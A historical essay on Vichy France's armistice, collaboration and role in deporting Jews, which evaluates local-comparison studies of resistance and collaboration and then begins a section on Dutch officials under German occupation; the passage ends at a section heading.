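| Prisoners of war | Captivity until a peace treaty | Germany took about 1.6 million, and close to a million were still there near the end of the war |

Germany could also cancel the agreement at any time if it judged that France had broken it, while France had no such right. The prisoners became Germany's most effective means of pressure, because nearly every French village had men in German camps. A peace treaty was supposed to free them, but none was ever signed.

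The fleet caused an immediate breach with Britain. Germany had promised not to use the French ships for war, but the British did not believe it. Kennedy (1940) reported from London that the British ambassador had instructions to urge Admiral François Darlan, the French naval commander, to scuttle the fleet if he could not send it to Britain or America. The French foreign minister assured Biddle, an American diplomat, that France would never surrender its ships to the enemy, and it never did. But on 3 July the British navy attacked the French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed nearly 1,300 sailors. For years, Pétain's ministers used the attack as proof that Britain was no friend.

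A week later parliament met at Vichy. Pierre Laval, a former prime minister who had joined Pétain's government, wanted parliament to hand over its powers. Time's *Obituary of a Republic* reports only three dissenters in the lower house and one in the upper house in separate votes. At the joint session on 10 July, 569 members voted to let Pétain draw up a new constitution, 80 voted against and 20 declared abstentions, according to Masaryk University's *La France dans la Seconde Guerre mondiale*. The Communists had already lost their seats, and some of the most determined opponents of the armistice were on a ship to Morocco, but this was still largely the parliament that had come in with a left-wing majority in 1936. The next day Pétain made himself head of state and suspended parliament, and he never put a new constitution into force.

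### What Vichy offered and what it got

By the autumn Britain was still fighting. Jackson compares the armistice to a noose around France's neck: the demarcation line between the two zones had paralysed trade, the prisoners were still in Germany and the occupation payments were draining the treasury. When Hitler's train passed through France in October 1940, Pétain tried to bargain. Hitler had failed to defeat Britain in the air and needed Spain, Italy or France to attack British power in the Mediterranean. But Spain and Italy both wanted French colonies, so he could not satisfy all three. He and Pétain met at Montoire on 24 October and settled nothing, but a photograph of their handshake went around the world. Six days later Pétain said on the radio that he had accepted the principle of collaboration freely, and that "It is I alone who will be judged by History."

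Laval had already begun making concessions that the armistice did not require. That autumn he agreed to give Germany the French stake in the copper mines at Bor in Yugoslavia and nearly 200 tonnes of gold that Belgium's central bank had entrusted to France for safekeeping. In November Germany began expelling tens of thousands of French speakers from annexed Lorraine into the unoccupied zone. On 10 December Hitler ordered his generals to plan the seizure of the rest of France in case its colonies rebelled. Three days later Pétain dismissed Laval for reasons that remain unclear. Jackson doubts that Pétain objected to collaboration itself, since Admiral Darlan, who soon took Laval's place, went further with it.

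In May 1941 Darlan negotiated the Paris Protocols, which offered Germany more military help than any other agreement Vichy made. Germany would get the use of airfields in Syria, then under French rule, to support a revolt against the British in Iraq. It would also get a supply route through the Tunisian port of Bizerte and a submarine base at Dakar in West Africa. In return Germany cut the occupation payments from 400 million francs a day to 300 million, agreed to release prisoners who had fought in the First World War, and eased some of the controls at the demarcation line. Darlan wanted larger political concessions before he opened the African bases, and Weygand, by then Vichy's delegate in North Africa, fought the plan in cabinet. German aircraft used the Syrian airfields, which led the British and de Gaulle's Free French to invade Syria in June. Hitler was about to attack the Soviet Union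 and lost interest in the rest of the agreement.

In July the American ambassador, Leahy, asked Darlan and Pétain about the African bases. Darlan replied that nobody would get them as long as relations with Germany rested on the armistice, and Pétain told Leahy that he could guess what Darlan meant. They seem to have been holding the bases back for better terms, which Germany never offered.

Germany forced Pétain to take Laval back in April 1942, and by then it wanted workers. Fritz Sauckel, who ran the German labour programme, demanded 250,000 from France that summer. Laval proposed an exchange, the *relève* (relief), in which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who volunteered. He launched it in June in a broadcast in which he also said he wished for a German victory. Too few workers volunteered, and in September a law allowed the government to direct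 people into work. In February 1943 the government called up whole age groups of young men under the compulsory labour service (STO). More than 600,000 French workers went to Germany under these schemes, and Germany sent home about 90,000 prisoners.

The financial bargain was no better. According to White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, occupation payments took more than a quarter of France's national output each year. The payments helped to fund the German orders that French factories filled. Germany raised the daily charge to 500 million francs after November 1942. Using a model of the economy, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) estimate in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that the loss was equivalent to 16 per cent of French consumption for twenty years. Forced labour and price controls added to this loss.

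In 2008 the same economists published *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Currying Maximum Favor*, Vichy gave far more money and manpower than the armistice required because in 1941 its leaders expected Britain to surrender and wanted a good place in a German Europe. Germany had paid its former enemies reparations worth 83 per cent of one year's output between 1923 and 1931, and France paid more in a much shorter time. The economists think the French payments were probably close to the most that a conqueror can take from a state it leaves intact. Lund's research on Danish food also suggests that Germany could get a great deal by leaving the local government in charge.

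In November 1942 Vichy lost what bargaining power it had. American and British troops landed in French North Africa, and the Germans occupied the southern zone and disbanded Vichy's army. Pétain could have resigned or gone to Algiers, but he stayed. A year later he tried to broadcast a promise that parliament would regain its authority on his death, but the Germans stopped him, and listeners heard an operetta instead.

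### The National Revolution

Vichy's domestic policy had little to do with German demands. Its leaders blamed the defeat on the Republic, and above all on the Popular Front, the left-wing alliance that had won the 1936 election. Under a programme they called the National Revolution, they replaced "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" with "Work, Family, Fatherland", brought the Church back into the schools, dissolved the national trade union federations and put leading politicians of the Republic on trial. The antisemitic far right had never come close to winning an election, but its ideas were now in government. Its leading thinker, Charles Maurras, spoke of a "divine surprise", according to Jacobin's *How France’s Vichy Regime Became Hitler’s Willing Collaborators* (2020).

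The American historian Robert Paxton showed that Vichy's programme came mostly from French quarrels of the 1930s. In an interview with Dawsey, in *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism*, he explains that the German records for 1940 are full of references to military security and the extraction of booty, but show little German interest in how Vichy ran France's internal affairs. Vichy also relied largely on officials who had served the Republic, and many of them kept their posts after the liberation.

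Anti-Jewish laws were part of the programme from the start. The statute of 3 October 1940 barred Jews from senior public posts, the officer corps, teaching and the press, and applied in both zones and in Algeria. A law passed the next day allowed prefects to intern foreign Jews. Historians have found no German order for the statute. The German military administration had issued its own decree for the occupied zone a week earlier, and Vichy's defenders argue that the ministers acted to keep control of anti-Jewish policy. But Vichy defined Jews more broadly than the Germans did, and its statute also covered territory where Germany issued no decrees. In 2010 Serge Klarsfeld, a lawyer and historian of the deportations, published a draft of the statute made harsher by handwritten changes that he identified as Pétain's.

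At that stage Germany did not even want to make France hostile to Jews. Paxton told Dawsey that Germany hoped to use the country as a dumping ground for German Jews, and in October 1940 it sent several thousand across the demarcation line until Vichy protested. The Germans only later saw Vichy's antisemitism as something to encourage.

### The round-ups of 1942

In June 1942 the SS demanded that France hand over Jews from both zones. The German police in France numbered only a few thousand and could not carry out mass arrests alone. Laval and René Bousquet, the head of the French police, agreed that French policemen would arrest foreign and stateless Jews, on the understanding that Germany would leave French citizens alone for the time being. Laval himself proposed that children under 16 be deported with their parents, although many had been born in France and held French citizenship.

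On 16 and 17 July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, more than 4,000 of them children. They worked from their own index of names and addresses, compiled from a census of Jews. They held families for days in the Vélodrome d'Hiver, a covered cycling stadium, with little water and almost no medical care. In August, police in the southern zone, where there were no German troops, rounded up foreign Jews and handed them over to the Germans. Police in that zone handed over about 10,000 Jews that year.

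Jackson puts the number of Jews deported from France at 75,000, of whom fewer than 3,000 survived. More than half were deported in 1942, mostly after arrests by French police. About a third were French citizens, whom the 1942 understanding had protected only temporarily. At Pétain's trial in 1945, the deportations received less attention than a telegram he may have sent to Hitler after the failed Allied landing at Dieppe. He was charged with treason, and many jurors and witnesses judged him mainly for what he had done to France's honour and its alliances.

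### The shield and its critics

In a farewell message of August 1944, Pétain defended himself by telling the French that when he could no longer be their sword, he had tried to remain their shield. The writer Robert Aron gave the idea its most influential form in his *Histoire de Vichy* (1954), which presented Pétain and de Gaulle as serving France in different ways. On this account, Vichy gave ground slowly and kept the Germans from ruling France as they ruled Poland.

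Some of Vichy's enemies accepted part of this argument. Raymond Aron, a sociologist who had attacked the regime from London throughout the war, published a more lenient note shortly before the trial. He thought the French administration had perhaps softened the occupation for two and a half years by standing between the Gestapo and the population. The benefits, in his view, were real but modest and hard to measure. He saw no excuse for Pétain's conduct after November 1942.

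Paxton's *Vichy France* (1972) challenged the idea that Vichy had protected the French. Robert Aron had relied mainly on transcripts of post-war trials, but Paxton could check the defendants' claims against German records captured by Allied troops. These showed Vichy repeatedly making offers that Germany ignored, and Paxton concluded that it was seeking a place in Hitler's Europe rather than using collaboration as a delaying tactic. Paxton also compared France with occupied countries that had no such government, and found no sign that the French had eaten better or sent fewer workers to Germany.

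In France, a scholar reviewed the book unfavourably in the *Revue française de science politique*, while *Le Monde* praised it, and older and more conservative readers tended to reject it. Historians who later gained access to French archives mostly confirmed its account of the government but corrected its picture of the population. John Sweets's *Choices in Vichy France* (1986), a study of the city of Clermont-Ferrand and its region, found much more hostility to the regime than the image of a nation of Pétain's followers suggested.

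The argument over whether Vichy protected Jews has lasted longest. About three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, a much higher share than in the Netherlands. Alain Michel, a French-Israeli historian, argued in 2012 that Vichy had saved French Jews by sacrificing foreign ones. Other historians give more credit to the size of the country, the Italian zone, and the many people who hid Jews. Laval's conduct gives the defence of Vichy some support. In September 1942, after Catholic bishops had protested publicly, he told the Germans he could not keep to their deportation timetable. In August 1943 he refused to sign a law stripping recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship, and Germany did not remove him from office for it.

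These refusals slowed the deportations, so a French government could sometimes protect people by refusing. They also weaken the claim that Vichy had no choice in July 1942, when it supplied the policemen without whom the Germans could not have arrested so many people. The shield argument is strongest for the armistice, which kept southern France free of German troops for more than two years. It fails for the anti-Jewish statute and for most of the gifts to Germany, because the Germans had not threatened anything worse in those cases.

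### Arresting German spies

Vichy also arrested German agents, which fits neither a puppet government nor Paxton's emphasis on its eagerness. Simon Kitson's history of these arrests, published in French in 2005 and reviewed by Bowles (2005), draws on French counter-intelligence files that the Germans seized in 1943, the Soviet army took to Moscow, and Russia returned in the 1990s. Between 1940 and 1942 the French services arrested about 2,000 people for spying for Germany. At least four-fifths were French citizens, and most spied for money or extra food. The services beat and half-drowned some of them during interrogation. Bowles reports about 100 recommended death sentences, but puts executions at about 20 in one place and about 40 in another. The services had to release Germans once the German authorities had identified them, though they could delay this for more than a year by moving prisoners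 from jail to jail.

Former officers of these services have claimed that they belonged to the resistance, and they did pass some reports on German forces to London. But they also arrested 177 British and Gaullist agents in 1941. Kitson concludes that they were defending Vichy's sovereignty against both sides. To negotiate with Germany as a partner, Vichy had to control its own territory, which it could not do if Germans were recruiting informers in its ministries. The officers were sincerely anti-German, but their work did more to sustain state collaboration than to undermine it. Pétain's defenders can fairly cite the arrests of German spies as evidence that he wasn't a German agent, but those arrests are poor evidence of a secret alliance with Britain.

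### How opinion turned

The prefects' reports are especially important for France because the large sample surveys of the period seem to have avoided politics as their main subject, according to *Les enquêtes sociales sous Vichy* (2014). The French labour ministry has published extracts from the monthly summaries of the prefects' reports, in which readers can follow the change on questions of work.

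At first people worried mostly about jobs. Unemployment dominates the Ministère du Travail's *Extraits des synthèses mensuelles des rapports des préfets de Vichy* from the defeat until early 1941. Collaboration was unpopular almost as soon as Pétain announced it, and the news from Montoire shocked people who had assumed that he was secretly working with the British. Many continued to believe this, and when he sacked Laval in December 1940, the public took it as a sign that he disliked collaboration. Bowles, who has studied Vichy's newsreels, thinks that films of the small army in training encouraged the same illusion until about the end of 1941.

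The government lost public support first. Veillon (2026) describes an upheaval in food, transport and clothing that affected all of daily life. By the winter of 1941–42 the adult ration in towns provided roughly 1,200 calories a day, about half of what a person needs. In August 1941 Pétain complained on the radio of an "ill wind" blowing from several regions, and Pierre Laborie, a historian of French wartime opinion, dates the break between the public and the regime to that year. In January 1942 prefects reported alarm at plans to close factories and fear among small manufacturers. The government's propaganda became harsher as fewer people paid attention to it.

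Three shocks followed in 1942. Laval's wish for a German victory offended people who had tolerated him. People in the southern zone who had seen no German troops witnessed the round-ups of Jews, and Archbishop Jules-Géraud Saliège of Toulouse had a letter read in his churches declaring that Jews were men and women like any others. In November the Germans occupied the south, which removed the main benefit Vichy could still claim. Over the same months, the Allied landings in Africa and the fighting at Stalingrad made a German defeat plausible.

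The labour draft of February 1943 turned discontent into disobedience. Until then a family that disliked Vichy could obey it at little risk, but now obedience meant sending a son to work in factories in German cities that the Allies were bombing. The labour inspectors applying the law came under strong pressure from workers, employers and young people, according to the Ministère du Travail. Their superiors in Paris and Lyon were zealous, while those in Lille openly obstructed the law. Hundreds of thousands of men avoided the draft with false papers, protected jobs or the help of farmers. Only a minority joined the *maquis*, the armed bands in the hills, but all the evaders needed neighbours who would keep quiet.

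By then some resisters wanted a better measure of public opinion than rumour. *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance en France occupée* (Grémy, 2012) describes how Max Barioux's intelligence network in the south had to stop work because the Germans were hunting it. He fled to Paris at the end of 1943, taught himself polling and set up a secret institute to inform London, Algiers and the resistance.

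The French remained fond of Pétain after they had lost trust in his government. On 26 April 1944 he visited Paris for the first time since the defeat, to mourn the victims of Allied bombing. A large crowd cheered him outside the city hall, and four months later Parisians filled the same streets to cheer de Gaulle.

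## Local differences in France and what they show

French opinion turned against Vichy in most places at about the same time, and so much happened in 1942 and 1943 that historians cannot easily isolate one cause. Social scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing places within France. The armistice put neighbouring towns under different authorities, and the First World War had sent men from neighbouring towns to serve under different generals. If towns that were otherwise alike behaved differently after 1940, their different governments or generals may be the reason. Researchers have used such comparisons to ask whether leaving a native government in place reduces resistance, and whether a trusted leader can make collaboration respectable. Others have used the history of wartime France to question the common assumption that nationalism makes people resist.

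### Towns on either side of the demarcation line

Denmark before 1943 suggests that an occupier meets less resistance when it leaves a local government in place. But Germany left the Danes their government partly because it expected them to stay quiet, so comparing Denmark with Poland would not separate the effect of local government from Germany's reasons for allowing it.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, studied the demarcation line between the German-occupied zone and the Vichy zone because they wanted a case where something close to chance had decided who lived under native rule. Germany had good reasons for dividing France, but Ferwerda and Miller argued that the exact path of the line was arbitrary, so a village just north of it could as easily have been just south.

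Their method, a *regression discontinuity design*, can be used wherever a sharp cut-off decides who receives something. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores 70 or more in an exam. Applicants who score 90 differ in many ways from those who score 50, but applicants with 70 are nearly the same as applicants with 69. If those with 70 later earn noticeably more, the scholarship is the likely reason. The researcher fits a trend on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the two trends at that point. On a map, the border is the cut-off, and a town's distance from it takes the place of the exam score. The method fails if anything else that affects the outcome also changes abruptly at the border.

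Ferwerda and Miller counted acts of sabotage and armed attacks by the resistance in communes, France's smallest municipalities. They studied four departments that the line crossed: Charente, Vienne, Cher and Saône-et-Loire, which together had about 1,550 communes. They compared places within 10 to 25 kilometres of the line, and dropped the communes that the line cut in two because the records did not show which side an attack took place on.

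They found more resistance on the German side and concluded that native rule had significantly reduced it. They attributed this to political co-optation, since groups that received a share of authority had less reason to fight. Violence was greater where the groups Vichy excluded were strong. These groups were mainly on the left, which Vichy blamed for the defeat.

### Railways along the line

In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro (2016) re-examined the same departments and argued that those on either side of the line were not comparable. They begin with a meeting held three days before the armistice talks, which the German historian Hermann Böhme had described in 1966. At the meeting, Hitler set out seven guidelines for the armistice, only one of which concerned the shape of the occupied zone. General Alfred Jodl drew the line on a map so that Germany would keep two connections.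 One ran across central France from Belfort, near the German frontier, through Le Creusot, Moulins, Bourges and Tours to Nantes. The other ran south from Tours through Angoulême and Bordeaux to Spain. Within days Hitler had made clear to Mussolini and to Franco's envoys that these connections were railways.

Germany also wanted a French government to accept the terms, so it had reason to leave as much territory unoccupied as it could spare. A border drawn to take in a railway and little beyond it will tend to run close to that railway on the occupied side. Kocher and Monteiro found that, among communes within 20 kilometres of the line in the four departments, the average distance to the nearest double-track railway was 3.6 kilometres in the occupied zone and 11.7 kilometres in the Vichy zone. Charente and Vienne had no double track on the Vichy side.

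At least two-thirds of the sabotage in the study was directed at railways, above all at main lines that carried German troops and supplies. Only 17 per cent of the communes had a double-track line running through them, but 78 per cent of the sabotage took place there. Kocher and Monteiro therefore made separate comparisons among communes with main lines and among those without. The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per commune when they repeated this test with Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage counts.

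| Communes compared | Occupied zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 km of the line, with a double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Within 10 km of the line, without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Within 20 km of the line, with a double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Within 20 km of the line, without one | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All four departments, with a double-track railway | 1.81 | 2.07 |
| All four departments, without one | 0.13 | 0.13 |

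Sabotage depended heavily on whether a commune had a main railway line and hardly at all on which zone it was in. Armed attacks on Germans and their helpers followed railways less closely, but Kocher and Monteiro again found no significant difference between the zones after separating communes with main lines from those without.

The disagreement did not come from the data, since the two teams had placed 97 per cent of the communes identically and had put none on opposite sides of the line. Kocher and Monteiro also objected that there was little evidence at the line itself, where the method depends on it most. Of the 119 communes within two and a half kilometres of the line, 106 were excluded because the line cut through them.

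Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015. They accepted that the north–south connection was a railway, but said the one across central France might have been a road or some other line of communication. They also pointed out that local commanders and later negotiations had moved the demarcation line in places for various reasons. When they controlled for the total length of railway track in each commune, counting double track twice, they still found more railway sabotage on the German side.

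Kocher and Monteiro answered that all the towns Böhme listed lay on main railway lines and that no motorway ran between them. They also thought that counting double track twice was a poor measure of a line's value to saboteurs, who had little reason to attack a single-track branch line between two small towns in Vienne and strong reason to attack a main line to the Atlantic. Branch lines were common in both zones, so including them blurred the contrast between them. When Ferwerda and Miller used only lines with more than one track, they too found no significant difference between the zones.

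Controlling for railways also cannot fully fix the design. Larger towns, main roads and factories tend to lie along main railway lines, and all of them can attract saboteurs. In Vienne and Charente the chief trunk road ran beside the Bordeaux railway, and Le Creusot had the most important munitions works in the country. Once researchers find one large difference at the border, they have no good reason to assume it is the only one, even if the demarcation line had ended up beside the railways by accident.

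So the claim to have found a natural experiment fails, but the idea behind it may still be right, because the corrected comparisons are too imprecise to rule it out. Only 71 communes within 10 kilometres of the line had a double-track railway, and the number of attacks varied so much among them that the comparisons could easily have missed a true difference of one or even two attacks per commune. Kocher and Monteiro say they have not worked out what caused sabotage in France.

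The timing of the attacks is a further difficulty. A rough comparison of the two teams' counts suggests that about two-thirds of the sabotage came after the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. German troops had moved into the southern zone in November 1942, so by the time of the landings both zones had been occupied for more than a year and a half. Even a well-measured gap between the zones would mostly show whether two years of Vichy rule had a lasting effect, and would be much weaker evidence of how people behaved before German troops arrived in the south.

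Kocher and Monteiro concluded more generally that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research into how the groups came to differ. This exchange supports their conclusion, because Böhme's account of one meeting did more to settle the dispute than any change in the statistics.

### Pétain's regiments at Verdun

People across France heard Pétain endorse collaboration on the radio at the same time, so his influence is hard to separate from everything else that happened in the autumn of 1940. In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023) looked for towns with an unusually close tie to him, which they identified through the 1916 battle of Verdun, where he had made his name.

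In 1914 the French army raised its infantry regiments locally, so each town was linked to particular regiments. The army rotated these regiments through the battle of Verdun. Pétain commanded there directly from 26 February to 1 May, and regiments that arrived between May and December served under other generals. The army treated its line regiments as interchangeable, and the politics of a regiment's home town had no bearing on when it went to Verdun. The researchers therefore treated the timing as close to random and compared towns whose regiments had served under Pétain with other towns in the same department. The two groups had voted in similar ways in the election of 1914, before the battle.

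Cagé and colleagues measured collaboration using a list of 95,314 names from French military intelligence at the end of the war. In an earlier version of the study, dated December 2020, they coded the list by hand and matched the people to some 35,000 municipalities. It covers members of fascist parties, volunteers for German units, members of the paramilitary forces that hunted Jews and resisters, and some economic collaborators. These were active supporters, about one French person in 400, and we can learn little from them about the far larger number who accommodated.

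Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun had about 7 per cent more listed collaborators per head than comparable towns. Several checks in the 2020 version suggest that neither serving under Pétain nor serving at Verdun was enough alone. There was no increase in towns whose regiments had served at Verdun just after Pétain's promotion, or in towns whose men had served under him elsewhere. Service in other famous battles, such as the Marne, had no such effect. Regiments under Pétain did not suffer unusually heavy losses, which makes it less likely that the trauma of combat explains the difference.

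The researchers concluded that Pétain and the veterans strengthened each other's influence. People trusted veterans of Verdun because they had risked their lives for the country, so Pétain's views sounded patriotic when veterans repeated them at home. The researchers also suggested why some of these towns stayed loyal in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was losing. Pétain's old soldiers had a personal reason to defend him, because having served under him at Verdun would no longer be much of an honour if France came to regard him as a traitor.

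The Pétain towns also moved to the right in elections between the wars. In 1936, Pétain gave a front-page newspaper interview against the Popular Front two days before the second round. Between the first round and the second, a week later, the Pétain towns swung 7 percentage points from left to right compared with other towns, counting only parties that stood in the second round. But their vote for the left was already 11 per cent lower in 1919, when Pétain played little part in politics, so something other than his opinions may explain some of the gap.

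French historians attacked the study before its publication. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes their objections to both halves of the data in *Heroes and Villains* (2024), a blog post named after the article. The historians argued that heavy losses and new drafts had thoroughly mixed the regiments by 1916. They looked at infantrymen of the 1914 class who had enlisted through Châteauroux, the base of the 90th regiment, and had died by the end of 1916. Only a tenth of these men were in the 90th when they died, and only a tenth of the men of that class who died in the 90th came from Châteauroux.

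They also distrusted the list of names. Nobody knows who compiled it or how. It had belonged to Colonel Paul Paillole, a former intelligence officer who had left his post by the end of 1944. It names 9,403 members of the French Popular Party, one of the main fascist parties, but historians estimate the party had 40,000 to 50,000.

Cagé and colleagues tested the second objection in the appendix to the published article by replacing the list with names from American wartime intelligence and from records of French volunteers who fought on the eastern front in German uniform. The difference was still between 5.6 and 6.9 per cent. They also used a regression discontinuity of their own, comparing towns close to the boundaries between regiments' recruiting areas, and got about 10 per cent. Towns on the two sides did not differ significantly in their vote for the left in 1914, but that estimate was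 too imprecise to rule out a pre-war difference larger than the supposed effect.

In reply to the objection about mixed regiments, the researchers argued that mixing only weakens the measured link, so the real effect must be larger than 7 per cent. Gelman agrees that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But he points out that a weaker signal is also harder to distinguish from other differences between regions. The towns in each group form large blocks on the map, so the study has far fewer independent cases than its 35,000 municipalities. Gelman adds that the average municipality had only 2.42 names on the list. The Pétain towns may have had more collaborators, or whoever made the list may have recorded them more thoroughly there.

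The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. If the Châteauroux figures were typical, a town linked to one of Pétain's regiments sent only slightly more men to serve under him than other towns did. For so small a difference to raise collaboration by 7 per cent, service under Pétain would have had to influence each man and his neighbours very strongly. That is possible, but less plausible than a 7 per cent increase may sound.

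The study therefore offers suggestive evidence that a trusted leader can make collaboration respectable. The swing of 1936 is the strongest evidence, because it came so soon after Pétain spoke. The evidence from collaborators is weaker, and joining a fascist party was an odd way to show loyalty to Pétain. He had not asked the French to join these parties, and their leaders in Paris often attacked his government as half-hearted.

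### Nationalists on both sides

In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) challenge the common assumption that nationalism makes a population resist foreign rule. Two of them are also critics of the demarcation-line study, and the paper relies on a detailed history of occupied France rather than on statistics. They chose France because it was strongly nationalistic, so on the usual view one would expect wide resistance. They point out that its government instead collaborated, although it could have gone on fighting in 1940 and could have changed sides later.

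Kocher and colleagues argue that nationalism does not by itself determine what a nationalist will do. A nationalist wants the country to be strong and independent, but has to decide what threatens it and what will help it recover. Political leaders supply the answers and tie nationalist feeling to their other goals. In their account, the answer that prevailed in France depended mainly on competition between political camps at home and on the international outlook, which in 1940 meant the expectation that Germany would win.

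The leading figures of 1940 fit the first part of this argument. Pétain and de Gaulle were both career officers who spoke constantly of France's greatness. The Vichy officers who arrested German spies were nationalists serving a collaborating state. Since resisters and collaborators shared nationalism, it cannot explain on its own why they chose differently.

Domestic rivalry explains much of what Vichy did in power. The National Revolution gave the right a chance to defeat opponents it had failed to beat in the 1936 election, and a German victory would have made that gain permanent. Rivalry explains less about how Vichy came to power. The parliament that handed Pétain its powers was still largely the one elected in 1936, so many of the votes came from the camp Vichy was about to punish. Fear and confusion seem to have mattered more in July 1940 than party interest.

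Some early resisters came from the right, the camp that gained most from Vichy. Henri Frenay, an army captain who at first trusted Pétain, founded what became Combat, one of the largest resistance movements in the south. Honoré d'Estienne d'Orves, a royalist naval officer, set up an intelligence network for de Gaulle, and the Germans shot him in August 1941. Kocher and colleagues can reply that they are explaining where most people ended up, and the resistance did draw heavily on the left.

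The wider war influenced both leaders and ordinary people. Communist militants began killing German soldiers in August 1941, two months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, although communists had already led a large miners' strike in northern France that spring. Admiral Darlan, who had offered Germany bases in Africa, was in Algiers when American troops landed in November 1942, and he changed sides within days. Pétain and Laval had the same news but did not switch. Their position at home may explain this, since they had committed themselves fully to the regime and could expect little mercy from a liberated France.

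That explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to test. A historian can attribute Darlan's decision to the outlook abroad and Pétain's to rivalry at home, and could have swapped the two causes if the men had acted differently. Testing the argument would be easier if historians specified in advance which cause should matter more. French opinion does not settle whether events abroad or at home mattered more, because the German surrender at Stalingrad and the law on compulsory labour both came in February 1943. A Frenchman who began to disobey that spring may have thought Germany was losing, or may simply have wanted to stay out of a German factory.

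Kocher and colleagues nevertheless make the strongest case of the three for their main point, that strong nationalism doesn't reliably produce resistance, because one well-documented country is enough to show it. Showing what does produce resistance takes more evidence. On that question they come close to Ferwerda and Miller, despite their disagreement over railways, since both teams argue that people's willingness to resist depended partly on whether their own political camp had gained or lost power under the occupation.

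### What towns share

A comparison between towns can detect only the effects of things that differ between them. Two hypothetical towns might each have 50 active collaborators without Pétain's endorsement of collaboration. With it, one has 100 and the other, where many veterans of his regiments live, has 107. A researcher who compares the towns will report an effect of 7 per cent, although Pétain has at least doubled collaboration in both. Cagé and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure his effect on France as a whole and regard their estimate as a lower bound, but nobody knows how much higher the true figure might be.

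The same problem applies to most of the likely reasons for France's submission. People in every town had seen the army collapse and heard that Britain would soon be beaten, and nearly every town had men in German prison camps. The belief that Germany's victory would last hardly varied across the demarcation line, so comparing the two sides could not reveal its influence, even if it was the main reason people obeyed.

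Local records are also more likely to document people who blew up railway tracks or joined a fascist party than a clerk who kept doing his job. The three studies therefore deal mainly with small active minorities and the leaders who addressed them, although most French people accommodated the occupation.

Towns also had no say in the decision with the greatest consequences, the armistice that a few ministers and generals chose at Bordeaux in June 1940, when the French state could still have moved to Algiers. Research on the towns can help explain who later supported or fought that decision. To judge whether a different decision would have changed how the population behaved, a historian has to look at countries whose governments went into exile.

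## The Netherlands: officials without a government

Queen Wilhelmina and her cabinet left for England in mid-May 1940 and stayed at war with Germany until 1945. Paul Reynaud cited the Dutch as a precedent that June when he argued that France should fight on from abroad. The Dutch civil service stayed behind with instructions to carry on. Over the next four years, Dutch officials objected to many German orders but carried out most of them, including orders that prepared the deportation of the country's Jews. The large refusals came mainly from workers, students and farmers, starting with a strike in Amsterdam in February 1941.

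### The instructions of 1937

The Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War while Germany occupied most of Belgium, whose king and cabinet continued to govern from outside German-held territory. In 1937 the Dutch government of Hendrikus Colijn issued guidelines, the *Aanwijzingen*, for a similar occupation at home. According to *Initial Choices and Conditions*, a comparison of Dutch and French decisions in 1940, the head of state and the ministers were to go abroad, conduct diplomacy and govern the colonies. The secretaries-general were to keep the administration running at home "in the interests of the population". Because their service was conditional on those interests, officials had to judge for themselves when staying in office was doing the population more harm than good.

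The guidelines followed the Hague Convention, which treated an occupier as a kind of steward. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti has pointed out that this assumed a sharp line between the occupier's military interests and the daily life of a society. But Germany wanted Dutch factories, Dutch workers and eventually Dutch Jews, so almost any office could end up serving its aims.

The condition was also hard to apply. An official who weighed one new order against everything useful he did in his post would nearly always decide to stay, because each order added little, while his post might cover food, wages or policing. Because the guidelines referred to the population as a whole, he could weigh a grave loss to a small minority against modest services to everyone else. The government had kept the *Aanwijzingen* confidential, so many local officials had never studied them.

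The plan did make it easier for the cabinet to leave. Dirk Jan de Geer, the prime minister, had lost his nerve and would have preferred a compromise with Germany, but the cabinet had already agreed to go abroad and the invasion left no time to reopen the question. In France, Reynaud had no plan, and his divided cabinet had several weeks to argue over whether to leave, an argument he lost. De Geer raised the idea of a compromise again in London, where the queen overruled him and accepted his resignation in August. In February 1941 he slipped back to the occupied Netherlands through Portugal and tried, without success, to arrange an understanding with the Germans.

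### Serving the Reich Commissioner

For two weeks the secretaries-general answered to General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander-in-chief, who had stayed behind. On 29 May 1940 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi lawyer, took office as Reich Commissioner. He treated the secretaries-general as department heads under his direct orders, and on 21 June he empowered them to issue regulations with the force of law. They now had more formal power than before the war, when ministers and parliament stood above them, but less freedom, because Seyss-Inquart could overrule or dismiss them.

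Most of the officials stayed because they feared who would replace them. The Dutch Nazi party, the NSB, had won close to 4 per cent of the vote before the war and wanted their jobs. The fear was reasonable, since within about a year the Germans had put sympathisers in charge of justice, finance and education. Karel Frederiks at the interior ministry and Hans Max Hirschfeld, who ran trade and agriculture, stayed in their posts almost to the end of the occupation.

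The magazine article *Ontslagrecht dankzij de nazis* (Binnenlands Bestuur, 2020) describes how some Dutch officials also used the occupation to shape their own policy areas. In employment law, a senior labour official gained the power to grant or refuse employers permission to dismiss workers. Dutch and German interests aligned there until a regulation of March 1943 turned the system into a means of supplying workers to the German war industry. Jacob Lentz, who headed the inspectorate of population registers, had designed an identity card that the pre-war government rejected because it treated citizens as suspects. He was able to introduce it under the Germans, and it was extremely hard to forge.

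Gerhard Hirschfeld, the historian who wrote *Nazi Rule and Dutch Collaboration* (1988), has described much Dutch behaviour in the first year of the occupation as "attentism", a policy of waiting to see how the war would turn out. A private citizen could wait by doing very little, but a secretary-general still had to answer letters from the Germans while he waited.

### From a form to the trains

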